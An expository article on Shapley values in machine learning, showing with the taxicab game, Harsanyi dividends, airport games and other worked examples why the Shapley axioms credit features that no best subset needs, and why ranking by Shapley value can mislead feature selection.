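# Why Shapley values can credit features that the best model does not need

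## Crediting features and choosing features

The Shapley value is a formula from cooperative game theory that machine learning practitioners use to score the input variables, or features, of a predictive model. It can give a positive score to a feature that the best model does not include.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the formula in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its participants. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) later used it to split a harvest between a landlord and his peasants, and to value single gloves in a market where only pairs sell. In machine learning, the features replace the participants and the model's performance replaces the proceeds. The arithmetic is the same, but the purpose is often different. A landlord and his peasants all expect a share, while someone building a model may want to know which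 features to discard.

### How the Shapley value divides the credit

A payoff function C assigns a number C(S) to every subset S of a set F of n features. For example, C(S) might be the accuracy of a model that uses only the features in S. Such a subset is called a coalition in game theory and a submodel in machine learning. By convention the empty coalition has a payoff of zero, but a model with no features still gets some answers right, so accuracies need a small adjustment. In *Feature Selection Based on the Shapley Value*, for example, Cohen, Ruppin and Dror (2005) gave the empty coalition the accuracy of a classifier that always guesses the most common class. Subtracting that baseline from every payoff makes the empty coalition's payoff zero without changing the differences between coalitions.

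The marginal contribution of feature i to a coalition S that lacks it is C(S ∪ {i}) − C(S), the change in payoff when i joins. The Shapley value of i is an average of its marginal contributions.

Suppose we predict house prices from floor area and number of rooms. To use invented numbers, floor area alone gives a payoff of 10, the room count alone gives 4, and the two together give 10. The room count is useful when it is the only feature, but adds nothing to a model that already uses floor area.

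In its subset form, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ w(S) · [C(S ∪ {i}) − C(S)], with w(S) = |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!

where the sum runs over every coalition S that lacks i, and |S| is the number of features in S. With two features, each has only two coalitions to join: the empty one, with weight 0!·1!/2! = ½, and the one that holds the other feature, with weight 1!·0!/2! = ½. The room count therefore scores ½·4 + ½·0 = 2. Floor area scores ½·10 + ½·(10 − 4) = 8.

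The ordering form gives the same numbers and is easier to picture. Let the features join one at a time, in a random order, and record what each adds on arrival. If Pᵢ is the set of features that arrive before i, then

φᵢ = (1/n!) · Σ [C(Pᵢ ∪ {i}) − C(Pᵢ)]

where the sum now runs over all n! orders. For the house prices there are two orders:

| Order of arrival | Floor area adds | Room count adds |
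|---|---|---|
| area, then rooms | 10 | 0 |
| rooms, then area | 6 | 4 |
| Average | 8 | 2 |

The weights in the subset form come from counting the orders in which features can arrive. *Selective Inference for Shapley-Based Feature Selection in Nonlinear Regression Models* (Shida, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2026) explains that there are |S|! ways to arrange the features of S before i and (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange the rest after it, so w(S) is the probability that exactly the features in S arrive before i in a random order. Every coalition size gets the same total weight, 1/n, split equally among the coalitions of that size. With three features, the empty coalition has weight ⅓, each single feature ⅙, and the pair ⅓.

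So the room count gets a fifth of the credit, all of it from the order in which it is added first. Adding it to a model that already uses the floor area does not improve the model.

### The four axioms

The formula owes much of its standing to a uniqueness theorem. Four conditions single it out among all the ways of turning a payoff function into one score per feature:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the payoff of the full set, Σ φᵢ = C(F).
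- Null player: a feature that adds nothing to any coalition scores zero. If C(S ∪ {i}) = C(S) for every S that lacks i, then φᵢ = 0.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every coalition score the same. If C(S ∪ {i}) = C(S ∪ {j}) for every S that lacks both, then φᵢ = φⱼ.
- Additivity: the scores for a sum of two payoff functions are the sums of the scores. If (C + K)(S) = C(S) + K(S) for every S, then φᵢ(C + K) = φᵢ(C) + φᵢ(K).

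Authors count the axioms differently. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry gives Shapley's original set, which has three because its "carrier" axiom covers both efficiency and null player. If the empty coalition's payoff is not zero, the scores add up to C(F) − C(∅).

All four Shapley axioms have a plain meaning for features. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) takes efficiency to mean that the scores add up to the performance of the model trained on every feature, and symmetry to mean that identical features get identical scores. For additivity, Cohen and colleagues describe a modeller who cares about two performance measures, where a feature's score on the combined measure is the sum of its scores on each. They also point out that multiplying the payoff by a positive constant does not change the ranking of features.

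### Choosing features is a separate task

A Shapley value answers the question of how much credit each feature gets. Feature selection asks which features to keep. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, put the difference in terms of what comes out: attribution turns a payoff function into a list of n numbers, and selection turns it into a subset. The aim of selection is a high C(S) from a small S, and they record three usual ways of making that exact:

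- find the smallest S with C(S) ≥ t, for a chosen target t
- find the S with the highest C(S) among subsets of a chosen size k
- find the S that maximises C(S) − λ|S|, where λ is a price per feature

In the house-price example, a target of 10, a size of one feature, and any penalty per feature between 0 and 10 all select floor area alone.

Here, a best subset means a smallest subset of features that reaches the highest payoff. There can be more than one, and a feature may belong to all, some or none of them.

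| Kind of feature | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Null player | adds nothing to any coalition whatever | a column of random numbers |
| Redundant | adds nothing once all the other features are present | total income, beside wages and all other income |
| Replaceable | belongs to some best subsets but not to all | floor area in square metres, beside the same area in square feet |
| Unneeded | belongs to no best subset | the room count, beside floor area |

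These kinds of features overlap. A null player is both redundant and unneeded, since any subset that contains it would do as well without it. If adding features never lowers the payoff, every unneeded or replaceable feature is also redundant, because some subset without it achieves the highest payoff, and adding all the other features to that subset cannot lower the payoff.

However, a feature can belong to the best subset even if removing it from the full set loses no information. In the income example, suppose a lender sets credit limits by total income alone. Wages and other income together determine the total, so the total can be removed from the full set without losing information. But the total is the only single feature that determines the limit, so it is the only best subset. Anyone who removed it as redundant would need two features instead of one.

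The usual test for redundancy is the leave-one-out score, C(F) − C(F∖{i}), which is the drop in payoff when feature i is removed from the full set. In *MinShap*, Zheng and Raskutti (2026) first define the goal of selection as the smallest subset whose payoff equals that of the full set. Because searching all 2ⁿ subsets is infeasible, they then switch to keeping every feature with a positive leave-one-out score. The two definitions agree under a uniqueness assumption, but can disagree without it. For example, if the data include floor area in both square metres and square feet, each column has a leave-one-out score of zero, so the second definition keeps neither.

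If the payoff never falls as features join a coalition, only a null player, a feature that adds nothing to any coalition, has a Shapley value of zero. The Shapley value is a weighted average of a feature's marginal contributions. Since no contribution is negative and every weight is positive, the average is zero only if every contribution is zero, an argument Shida and colleagues use in their proof. A redundant, replaceable or unneeded feature therefore gets a positive score if it helps even one coalition.

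Giving credit to replaceable players was reasonable for Shapley's original purpose. In his glove market, one trader has a right glove, two others have a left glove each, and a pair sells for a dollar. The formula gives the right-glove trader about 67 cents and each left-glove trader about 17, whereas a competitive price would leave the left-glove traders with nothing. Shapley regarded their share as credit for the bargaining power of the crowded side of the market, even though a shopper who wants a pair needs only one of the left gloves.

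Covert and colleagues compare selection methods with the Shapley value as ways to explain a model, and they favour the Shapley value. They warn that selection methods are liable to pick just one of a group of correlated features, which may mislead someone trying to understand the model. That is a fair objection when the goal is explanation, but picking just one is useful to someone who wants a small model.

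### Ranking by Shapley value and keeping the top

Many people nonetheless use Shapley values to choose features. In rank-and-keep selection, they choose a payoff function, compute the Shapley value of every feature, and keep the k features with the highest values. A common variant keeps every feature whose value is above some threshold. In the house-price example, rank-and-keep with k = 1 correctly keeps only floor area, which has the highest value. A threshold of 1 also keeps the room count.

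Cohen and colleagues were early advocates of choosing features by Shapley value, and wrote that its "axiomatic qualities" may justify doing so. Their algorithm was more careful than plain rank-and-keep because it chose a few features at a time, and after each round it rescored the remaining candidates given those already chosen. They noted that taking more features per round made the algorithm more likely to include features with redundant contributions. Rank-and-keep is the extreme case, since it takes all k features in a single round.

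The simpler procedure spread anyway. *Shapley values for feature selection* (Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, 2021) reviewed the literature and found four articles that proposed a variant of it, two that applied it, and one that criticised it. One of the four, *Interpretable feature subset selection* (Tripathi, Hemachandra and Trivedi, 2020), explains what each axiom means for classification. Much of the later work starts from SHAP, which applies the Shapley value to the individual predictions of a fitted model. According to Zheng and Raskutti, the standard recipe is to rank features by their average absolute SHAP value and then apply a threshold chosen by the user. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) likewise reports that practitioners typically discard the features with small averages.

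The attraction is easy to see. A feature's usefulness depends on its company, and a score from one coalition can miss that, while the Shapley value looks at them all. There is also the matter of cost. With n features there are 2ⁿ subsets to search, and sampling a modest number of random orders gives approximate Shapley values much faster. (The exact calculation has no such advantage. Fryer and colleagues observe that it evaluates every subset on the way, so the best one is already there to read off.)

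Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, say that the axioms are one reason for the Shapley value's popularity and that most papers using it cite them. Papers also tend to call the value "principled". For example, *Evolutionary Router Feature Generation for Zero-Shot Graph Anomaly Detection with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) adopts it as a "principled metric" for filtering features that a language model has generated, some of which may be redundant, and takes a positive value as a sign of complementary information. However, the room count has a positive value even though it does not complement the floor area.

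Rank-and-keep was still in use in late November 2026, when Shida and colleagues published a significance test for the features it selects. Their regression keeps the k features with the highest Shapley-weighted reductions in loss, and the test then checks whether those scores could reflect noise in the data. The test does not rule out unneeded features, because its null hypothesis is that a feature contributes nothing to any coalition of the selected features. A significant result therefore means that the feature helps at least one coalition, so the room count would pass with enough data.

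Fryer and colleagues criticized the reasoning behind using attribution methods for feature selection. In their view, people they had encountered in universities and industry relied too heavily on the methods' axiomatic guarantees. They responded with a few toy games, each with three players and payoffs set by hand, including a "taxicab" game in which three passengers share a ride.

A single three-player game with made-up payoffs can refute the claim that the axioms by themselves guarantee that high-scoring features are the ones to keep. The axioms apply to every payoff function, whatever the data, the model or the number of features, so the guarantee would have to hold in that game too. Someone who objects that real data never look like the toy game may be right, but that objection relies on a claim about real data, which needs its own evidence. Toy games cannot show how often the problem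 occurs in practice. Fryer and colleagues call the insights from them too general for conclusions about any specific selection procedure, and they also ran simulations.

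## The taxicab game and where the credit comes from

In the taxicab game of Fryer and colleagues, features 1, 2 and 3 are worth 3, 7 and 10 on their own. A coalition of features is worth as much as its most valuable member, so the payoff is 10 whenever feature 3 is present.

The best subset is {3}, because feature 3 alone reaches the highest payoff and no other single feature does. The Shapley values of features 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 3 and 6, so features 1 and 2 receive 40% of the credit even though the best model does not need them.

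### What each feature adds in the six orders

Three features can arrive in six orders. In the table, bold type marks every gain that feature 1 or feature 2 makes.

| Order of arrival | Feature 1 adds | Feature 2 adds | Feature 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | **3** | **4** | 3 |
| 1, 3, 2 | **3** | 0 | 7 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0 | **7** | 3 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0 | **7** | 3 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
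| Total | 6 | 18 | 36 |
| Average | 1 | 3 | 6 |

Every bold number belongs to a feature that comes before feature 3. Features 1 and 2 add nothing once feature 3 is in place. Feature 1 adds value only when it comes first, because both of the other features are worth more. Feature 2 adds 7 when it comes first and 4 when it comes second, after feature 1.

The subset form of the formula gives the same result. Feature 2 can join four coalitions. It adds 7 to the empty coalition, which has weight ⅓, and 4 to {1}, which has weight ⅙, so its Shapley value is 7/3 + 2/3 = 3. The other two coalitions, {3} and {1, 3}, have half of the total weight, but feature 2 adds nothing to either. So features 1 and 2 get all their credit from coalitions that lack feature 3, the dominant feature, and anyone who has already decided to use feature 3 can ignore those coalitions.

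Feature 3's presence wipes out the gains from features 1 and 2. Fryer and colleagues describe those gains as "due to an interaction with a dominant feature", which could suggest that features 1 and 2 work well alongside feature 3. The wording is technically defensible, since two features interact whenever the payoff of the pair differs from the sum of their separate payoffs, in either direction. Here the pair is worth less than the sum, and this kind of interaction reduces the credit of both features.

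Payoffs of this shape can also come from an ordinary statistical model. Zheng and Raskutti describe a chain of three variables. X₁ has variance 1, X₂ is X₁ plus independent noise of variance 1, X₃ is X₂ plus more such noise, and the outcome Y is X₃ plus noise. If the payoff is the amount of Y's variance that a subset explains, X₁, X₂ and X₃ alone are worth 1, 2 and 3 respectively. A variable later in the chain makes the earlier ones superfluous, because X₁ influences Y only through X₂, and X₂ only through X₃. This is the taxicab game with different numbers, and Zheng and Raskutti's table of contributions has the same pattern of zeros. The Shapley values are ⅓, ⅚ and 11/6, so X₁ and X₂ together get 39% of the credit even though they add nothing to a model that already uses X₃.

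### How the formula divides an overlap

The table of orders shows where the credit comes from, but not why the overlap with feature 3 doesn't cancel it. To see why, we can break the payoff into pieces called Harsanyi dividends, which the economist John Harsanyi introduced in 1959.

In the house-price example, the solo payoffs of 10 and 4 add up to 4 more than the pair's payoff, so the pair has a dividend of −4. The Shapley value splits this dividend equally between the features, which leaves floor area with 10 − 2 = 8 and the room count with 4 − 2 = 2. The room count therefore keeps half of its solo credit, and floor area's score is lower by the same amount.

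In general, the dividend of a group is whatever remains of its payoff after subtracting the dividends of all its smaller subgroups:

D(S) = C(S) − Σ D(T), summed over every non-empty T that is a proper subset of S

Dehez (2023), in *Dividing the expected payoff resulting from joint actions*, recalls Harsanyi's result that a player's Shapley value is the sum of its equal shares in the dividends of all the groups it belongs to:

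φᵢ = Σ D(S)/|S|, summed over every S that contains i

For the taxicab game the calculation runs as follows.

| Group | Dividend | To feature 1 | To feature 2 | To feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 3 | 3 | | |
| {2} | 7 | | 7 | |
| {3} | 10 | | | 10 |
| {1, 2} | 7 − 3 − 7 = −3 | −1.5 | −1.5 | |
| {1, 3} | 10 − 3 − 10 = −3 | −1.5 | | −1.5 |
| {2, 3} | 10 − 7 − 10 = −7 | | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 10 − 20 + 13 = 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
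| Total | 10 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

Feature 2 starts with a solo credit of 7. Its overlap with feature 3 is also 7, so subtracting all of it would leave no credit, but the Shapley value subtracts only half, 3.5. It subtracts another 1.5 for the overlap with feature 1 and adds 1 from the dividend of the whole group.

*A Characterized Softmax for Distributing Standing Across Multiple Affiliations* (2026) interprets a pair's dividend by its sign: positive means synergy, negative means redundancy, and zero means independence. By that test, all three pairs in the taxicab game are redundant. Each of the three features can supply the first 3 units of payoff on its own, so the solo dividends count those units three times. The pair dividends subtract them three times, and the full group's dividend of +3 adds them back once. This +3 does not indicate synergy, because none of the features makes another more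 valuable.

The dividends alternate in the same way in a game that Dehez analyses, where several players shoot at one target and a coalition's payoff is the chance that at least one of them hits it. Single players have positive dividends, pairs negative, triples positive, and so on. Dehez remarks that these dividends "have no particular interpretation". If two players each hit half the time, the pair's payoff is ¾ and the overlap is ¼. Splitting the overlap evenly gives each player ½ − ⅛ = ⅜. This seems reasonable, since each player raises the other's chance of success by the same amount, and a team that wants the best odds needs both. The formula also splits the overlap evenly in the taxicab game, even though one feature there can replace the other but not the reverse.

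The dividends don't have to be split evenly. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) describes a family of scoring rules, called the Harsanyi set, that divide each group's dividend among its members in any proportions, as long as no share is negative and the shares add up to one. Every rule in the family satisfies the efficiency axiom, and the Shapley value is the one that always divides equally. Suppose that, in each group, the feature with the lowest solo payoff takes the whole dividend. Feature 1 then gets 3 − 3 − 3 + 3 = 0, feature 2 gets 7 − 7 = 0, and feature 3 keeps its full 10. These scores match the best subset. The Shapley axioms rule out this way of dividing, but it shows that the credit of features 1 and 2 depends on how the formula splits the overlaps.

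### A gain beside the dominant feature

An unneeded feature can also receive credit when it is added to a subset that contains the dominant feature. Suppose a bank wants to predict how each transaction changes an account's balance. Feature d records whether the transaction is a deposit or a withdrawal, feature k is the exact amount, and feature j records only whether the amount is small or large. Deposits and withdrawals are equally common and come in the same sizes. A subset's payoff is the share of the variance it explains, in tenths.

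Without d, the best prediction is always zero, because a large amount is as likely to go out as to come in. Every coalition that lacks d therefore has a payoff of 0. Suppose the other payoffs are C(d) = 6, C(d, j) = 8, C(d, k) = 10 and C(d, j, k) = 10. The best subset is {d, k}. Feature j isn't needed, because whether the amount is small or large can be worked out from the exact amount, k.

| Order of arrival | d adds | j adds | k adds |
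|---|---|---|---|
| d, j, k | 6 | **2** | 2 |
| d, k, j | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| j, d, k | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| j, k, d | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| k, d, j | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| k, j, d | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 25/3 | 1/3 | 4/3 |

Feature j receives credit in only one order, when it arrives after d and before k. This time the phrase about an interaction with a dominant feature is accurate, because the pair {d, j} has real synergy, with a dividend of 8 − 6 = 2. The pair {d, k} has a dividend of 4. The full group has a dividend of 10 − 6 − 2 − 4 = −2, because j and k improve on d in overlapping ways. Feature j therefore receives 2/2 − 2/3 = 1/3.

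In both games, the unneeded feature gets its credit when it is added before a better substitute. In the taxicab game, feature 3 is both the dominant feature and the better substitute for features 1 and 2. In the bank example, the better substitute for j is k, while the dominant feature, d, is a partner that j needs to be useful at all. A remedy that always added the dominant feature first would therefore leave features 1 and 2 with no credit, but would still leave j with some.

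A published example contains both kinds of gain. Molnar (2023), in *Interpreting Machine Learning Models With SHAP*, introduces the Shapley value through Alice, Bob and Charlie, who share a taxi home after dinner. Alice and Bob live together, and Charlie lives further away. Bob insists on a luxury cab, which usually adds 10 dollars. The fare for every possible group is:

| Passengers | Fare in dollars |
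|---|---|
| Alice | 15 |
| Bob | 25 |
| Charlie | 38 |
| Alice and Bob | 25 |
| Alice and Charlie | 41 |
| Bob and Charlie | 51 |
| All three | 51 |

The Shapley shares are $5.50 for Alice, $15.50 for Bob and $30 for Charlie. If the fares are payoffs and the passengers are features, Charlie is the dominant feature. The smallest group with a payoff of $51 is Bob and Charlie, so Alice is unneeded. Her credit comes mostly from the two of the six orders in which she gets into an empty taxi and adds $15, which account for $5 of her share. The remaining 50 cents comes from the one order in which she joins only Charlie, the dominant feature, and adds $3.

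### Equal scores, different best subsets

Two games can have the same Shapley values and completely different best subsets. A game that Dehez calls the dual provides an easy way to construct such a pair. The dual payoff of a group is the amount that the full set would lose if the whole group left:

C*(S) = C(F) − C(F∖S)

Dehez notes that a game and its dual always have the same Shapley values. In the dual of the taxicab game, the payoff of a set of features is the amount lost when that set is removed from the full game. Removing feature 1, feature 2, or both loses nothing, because feature 3 remains. Removing feature 3 loses 3, since feature 2 still supplies 7, and removing features 1 and 3 loses the same amount. Removing features 2 and 3 loses 7, and removing all three loses 10.

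Suppose that these losses are the payoffs of a new model. Feature 3 alone is worth 3, features 2 and 3 together are worth 7, and all three are worth 10. Features 1 and 2 are worth nothing without feature 3. Feature 2 improves the model once it has feature 3, and feature 1 improves it only once it has both. The dividends are 3 for {3}, 4 for {2, 3}, 3 for {1, 2, 3}, and zero for every other group. Splitting each dividend equally within its group gives feature 1 a score of 3/3 = 1, feature 2 a score of 4/2 + 3/3 = 3, and feature 3 a score of 3 + 4/2 + 3/3 = 6.

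| | Taxicab game | Its dual |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 1, 3, 6 | 1, 3, 6 |
| Dividends of pairs | none positive | none negative |
| Best subset | {3} | {1, 2, 3} |

The two games have identical scores, so no procedure that looks only at the scores can choose correctly in both. A rule that keeps only the top feature, which is right for the taxicab game, loses 7 of the 10 points in the dual. If the threshold is low enough to keep every feature, as the dual requires, two useless features are kept in the taxicab game.

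Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, reach a similar conclusion about SHAP, which applies the Shapley value to individual predictions. They split a prediction into effects of single features and interactions among groups of features. They point out that SHAP divides each interaction equally among the features involved, whether it is synergistic or redundant, so we cannot distinguish the two kinds from SHAP values.

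They also propose testing whether SHAP is trustworthy on a given dataset by fitting a generalised additive model, which predicts with a sum of separate curves, one per feature. If it is as accurate as the complicated model, they consider SHAP explanations generally trustworthy for that dataset. The test may be useful for explanation, but it does not protect against this problem. In Zheng and Raskutti's chain, the best prediction of Y is X₃, which an additive model can reproduce exactly. Yet under the version of SHAP that Enouen and Liu study, which replaces missing features with their expected values given the known ones, X₁ still gets credit equal to a third of its own value. That credit comes from the two orders in which X₁ is added first, when it is the only information available about X₃.

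### Dilution by similar features

In the taxicab game, the dominant feature keeps most of the credit, but it can lose that majority when many weaker features resemble one another.

Suppose one of n thermometers is accurate and has a payoff of 10. The other n − 1 are cheap, all show the same less accurate reading, and have a payoff of 9 each. As before, a coalition is worth as much as its best member. The best subset is the accurate thermometer alone.

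A cheap thermometer adds 9 if it arrives first and nothing otherwise. Each feature arrives first in 1/n of the orders, so a cheap thermometer's Shapley value is 9/n. The accurate thermometer adds 10 if it arrives first and 1 otherwise, which averages to 10/n + (n − 1)/n = 1 + 9/n.

| Number of features | Each cheap one | All cheap ones together | The accurate one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
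| 3 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 8.91 | 1.09 |

With ten features, the nine unneeded ones receive 8.1 of the 10 points. As the number of cheap thermometers grows, the accurate one's score falls towards 1, even though its accuracy has not changed. This limit equals both its advantage over the cheap ones and its leave-one-out score.

The accurate thermometer still ranks first, always by exactly 1 point, so keeping only the top feature would work. Rules based on shares of the credit do badly. For example, adding features in rank order until they account for 90% of the total credit would keep the accurate thermometer and eight cheap ones, even though the accurate one is enough.

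All of the cheap thermometers' credit comes from joining the empty coalition, which has weight 1/n. When n = 10, that puts a tenth of the total weight on just one of the 512 coalitions a feature can join. The weight is this large because Shapley values give every coalition size the same total weight. Acharya and de Raaij (2026) explain in *Feature Attribution*, lecture notes from a Harvard course, that a plain average over coalitions would put nearly all the weight on medium-sized ones and essentially ignore the very small and very large ones. Weighting the sizes equally avoids this, but it also means that a feature's performance on its own always has weight 1/n in its average.

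Duplicating a feature that the model needs also dilutes its credit. In *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance*, Catav, Ernst and colleagues (2020) consider an outcome that is true when f₁ and at least one of f₂ and f₃ are true. Each feature is a fair coin flip, and the payoff is mutual information, which measures how much a set of features reveals about the outcome. The Shapley values are 0.65 for f₁ and 0.15 for each of the other two. Adding three duplicates of f₁ lowers its value to 0.15 and raises f₂ and f₃ above it, to 0.18 each, even though the outcome still depends on the three original features in the same way.

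They describe a scientist who suspects that a biological mechanism causes a disease and therefore measures many proteins connected with it. The proteins carry much the same information, so each one's Shapley value falls, and the mechanism looks less important because the scientist investigated it thoroughly. Adding the copies' scores together would only partly correct this, since the four copies of f₁ have a combined score of about 0.59, compared with the original 0.65.

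*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) raises the same difficulty for explanations of single predictions. If a dataset with features A and B gains a third feature that always equals B, the modeller has to decide whether to count the copy as a player. That decision can change the explanation, because the scores must add up to the same prediction either way. Whether the dataset contains a copy at all often depends on arbitrary choices made in assembling it, such as listing temperature in one unit or two.

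### Sharing a fare and choosing a passenger

The taxicab game is named after a story in which its Shapley values make sense. Three passengers live along the same road, and riding home alone would cost them 3, 7 and 10 dollars. If they share a cab to the furthest house, the fare is 10 dollars, and they have to decide how to divide it.

All three passengers use the first 3 dollars' worth of road, so each pays 1 dollar for it. Only passengers 2 and 3 use the next 4 dollars' worth, so each pays 2 dollars. Passenger 3 rides the last stretch alone and pays 3 dollars. The totals are 1, 3 and 6 dollars, which match the Shapley values. The costs of the three stretches, 3, 4 and 3 dollars, are also the dividends of the dual game. Dilution looks sensible here too. If nine passengers live 9 dollars away and a tenth lives 10 dollars away, all ten should split the first 9 dollars, and the tenth should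 pay the last dollar alone.

The online course text *CoopGT* uses a ride of the same form, with solo fares of 6, 12 and 42, to show what a fair division has to avoid. Splitting the 42 equally would charge each passenger 14, which is more than the first two would pay alone. Charging 6, 6 and 30 gives the first passenger no benefit from sharing. The text leaves the Shapley value as an exercise. Splitting the fare for each stretch of road equally among the passengers still in the cab gives that value, which is 2, 5 and 35, so everyone saves something.

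The solo fares matter because they are real alternatives to sharing. Passenger 1 could have taken a separate cab for 3 dollars, and the passengers might all refuse to share under an arrangement that ignored this. Acharya and de Raaij account for the alternative by defining a group's value as the money it saves by riding together. Passengers 2 and 3 create a value of 7 by sharing, since two separate cabs would cost 17 and one costs 10. That is their dividend of −7 with the sign reversed. The redundancy between two features corresponds to a saving for two passengers, who would naturally split it evenly. The three passengers save 10 dollars in all, and the Shapley value gives 2 of them to passenger 1 and 4 to each of the others.

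Lin's *Cab Fare Splitting* starts from the same sort of social problem. Passenger A shares a cab with B and C, who live almost next door to each other. Riding alone, A would pay 14, and B or C would pay 16. B and C riding together would also pay 16 in total, and any ride with A and at least one of them costs 25. Splitting the fare equally seems unfair to B and C, who could leave A behind and pay 8 each, so A offers to pay a bit extra. Under the Shapley value, A pays 10.67 and B and C pay 7.17 each.

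Without C, the same method would charge A 11.50 and B 13.50, so B pays less than A only when its neighbour C is also in the cab. This is reasonable for passengers, because B and C can share the last part of the trip. If A, B and C were features, though, a modeller would need A and either B or C. B would be as useful to that model as it was before C was added, even though its score had fallen from 13.50 to 7.17.

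Choosing the passenger who pays most is a different problem from dividing the fare. In the taxicab game, that is passenger 3, whose destination determines the fare for any group that includes them. We can see this from the three solo fares alone. Passenger 2's fair share of 3 dollars is a poor reason to select passenger 2.

Catav and colleagues similarly accept that Shapley's axioms make sense for allocating costs to the people who benefit, but they question whether the axioms suit a scientist trying to learn which features matter. *Feature Importance* also doubts that axioms for statistical models should refer to every submodel. The taxi story lends some support to that doubt. Each group of passengers could really have taken its own ride, and the price of that ride affects what the passengers can reasonably ask of one another. But a modeller who has feature 3 need not credit feature 1 with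 the 3 points it would have added to a model that nobody intends to build.

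## Why the axioms require this credit

Passengers who split the fare for each stretch of road equally among the people still in the cab pay 1, 3 and 6 dollars. They could agree on another division, but the four Shapley axioms allow only this one. It follows from the axioms without any averaging over orders of arrival.

### Deriving the scores from the axioms

The taxicab game is the sum of three simpler games. Each one assigns a fixed value to every coalition that contains at least one feature from a list.

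| Who can earn the payment | Payment | Feature 1 scores | Feature 2 scores | Feature 3 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any feature | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| feature 2 or 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| feature 3 only | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Sum | 10 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

In the taxicab game, the amounts a coalition receives add up to its payoff. For example, {1, 2} receives 3 for containing at least one feature and 4 for containing feature 2, which makes 7.

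Where any feature can earn the payment, the three features are interchangeable. Symmetry gives them equal scores and efficiency makes the scores add up to 3, so each gets 1. Where only feature 2 or 3 can earn it, feature 1 is a null player and scores zero, while features 2 and 3 get 2 points each. Where only feature 3 can earn it, features 1 and 2 are null players and feature 3 gets all 3 points. By additivity, each feature's score in the taxicab game is the sum of its scores in these three games.

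The same steps work for any game in which a coalition is worth as much as its best member. Number the n features so that their solo payoffs rise, c₁ ≤ c₂ ≤ … ≤ cₙ, and set c₀ = 0. At least one of the features k to n must be present for a coalition to earn the increment cₖ − cₖ₋₁, so those n − k + 1 features share it equally:

φᵢ = Σ (cₖ − cₖ₋₁)/(n − k + 1), summed over k from 1 to i

No denominator is larger than n, so feature i always gets at least cᵢ/n. In this kind of game, an unneeded feature therefore scores zero only if it is also useless on its own. The formula also ranks the features by their solo payoffs, so the dominant feature always comes first.

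Littlechild and Owen published this result in 1973, in *A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case*, and applied it to airport landing charges. A runway long enough for the largest plane also serves every smaller one, so the cost of serving a group of planes is the cost of serving its largest member. Littlechild and Owen found that an existing proposal for setting the charges gave exactly the Shapley value. Thomson (2014), in *Cost allocation and airport problems*, calls the method the sequential equal contributions rule and remarks that people often come up with it when they first see the problem. Ranchers who share an irrigation ditch have long used it to divide maintenance costs.

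The four axioms determine the division in the taxicab game even when they apply only to airport games, the class it belongs to. The result therefore doesn't depend on applying the axioms to every conceivable game, including those that no dataset would produce. Márkus, Pintér and Radványi (2026) prove this in *The Shapley value for airport and irrigation games*, credit the result to Dubey (1982), and extend it to irrigation ditches that branch.

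### Which axioms to give up

The axioms give 1 point to feature 1 and 3 points to feature 2, although both features are unneeded. So no rule can satisfy all four axioms and also give zero to every unneeded feature. Dropping the axioms one at a time shows which are responsible. We assume throughout that adding a feature never lowers the payoff.

One alternative rule divides the full payoff equally among all the features that belong to at least one best subset. It satisfies efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom, and it gives the taxicab features 0, 0 and 10, but it violates additivity. If we apply it to the three simpler games separately, it gives the scores in the table, which add up to 1, 3 and 6. In the game where any feature can earn the payment, feature 1 is replaceable but still gets a share. In the combined game, feature 3 can earn all the payments by itself, so feature 1 is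 no longer needed, but additivity still requires its score to be 1, the sum of its scores in the simpler games.

The leave-one-out score is additive, treats equal features equally and gives null players zero. It also gives zero to every unneeded feature. But it violates efficiency, which requires the scores to sum to the full payoff. In the taxicab game, its scores are 0, 0 and 3, while the full payoff is 10.

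Even without symmetry, a rule that gives zero to every unneeded feature must violate efficiency or additivity. Suppose such a rule satisfies additivity. Take two features, A and B, and a game with a payoff of 1 for any coalition that has at least one of them. Now add a bonus game with a payoff of 1 for any coalition that contains A. In the combined game, A alone earns 2, the maximum, so B is unneeded and scores zero. B also scores zero in the bonus game, where it is a null player. By additivity, B must then score zero in the original game. Attaching the bonus to B instead shows that A must score zero there too. The two scores therefore add up to 0, but efficiency requires them to add up to 1. This holds even if the rule is free to favour one of two identical features.

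Replacing additivity with a more appealing axiom may not help either. Márkus and colleagues also discuss a set of axioms from Young (1985), which keeps efficiency and symmetry but replaces the other two axioms with marginality. Under marginality, a feature that makes the same marginal contributions in two games must get the same score in both. These axioms also lead to 1, 3 and 6:

- Feature 1 adds 3 to the empty coalition and nothing to any other. It would do the same if all three features had solo payoffs of 3, where symmetry and efficiency give it 1 point. It therefore gets 1 here too.
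- Feature 2 adds 7 to the empty coalition and 4 to {1}. It would do the same if the solo payoffs were 3, 7 and 7. In that game, feature 1 again gets 1 point, and features 2 and 3 split the other 6. Feature 2 therefore gets 3.
- Feature 3 gets the remaining 6 points, by efficiency.

Feature 1 makes the same marginal contributions in the taxicab game as in the game where all three solo payoffs are 3. It is not needed in the taxicab game, but in the other game it could be the best subset by itself. Any method that uses only feature 1's marginal contributions, including the Shapley value, therefore cannot distinguish between the two games.

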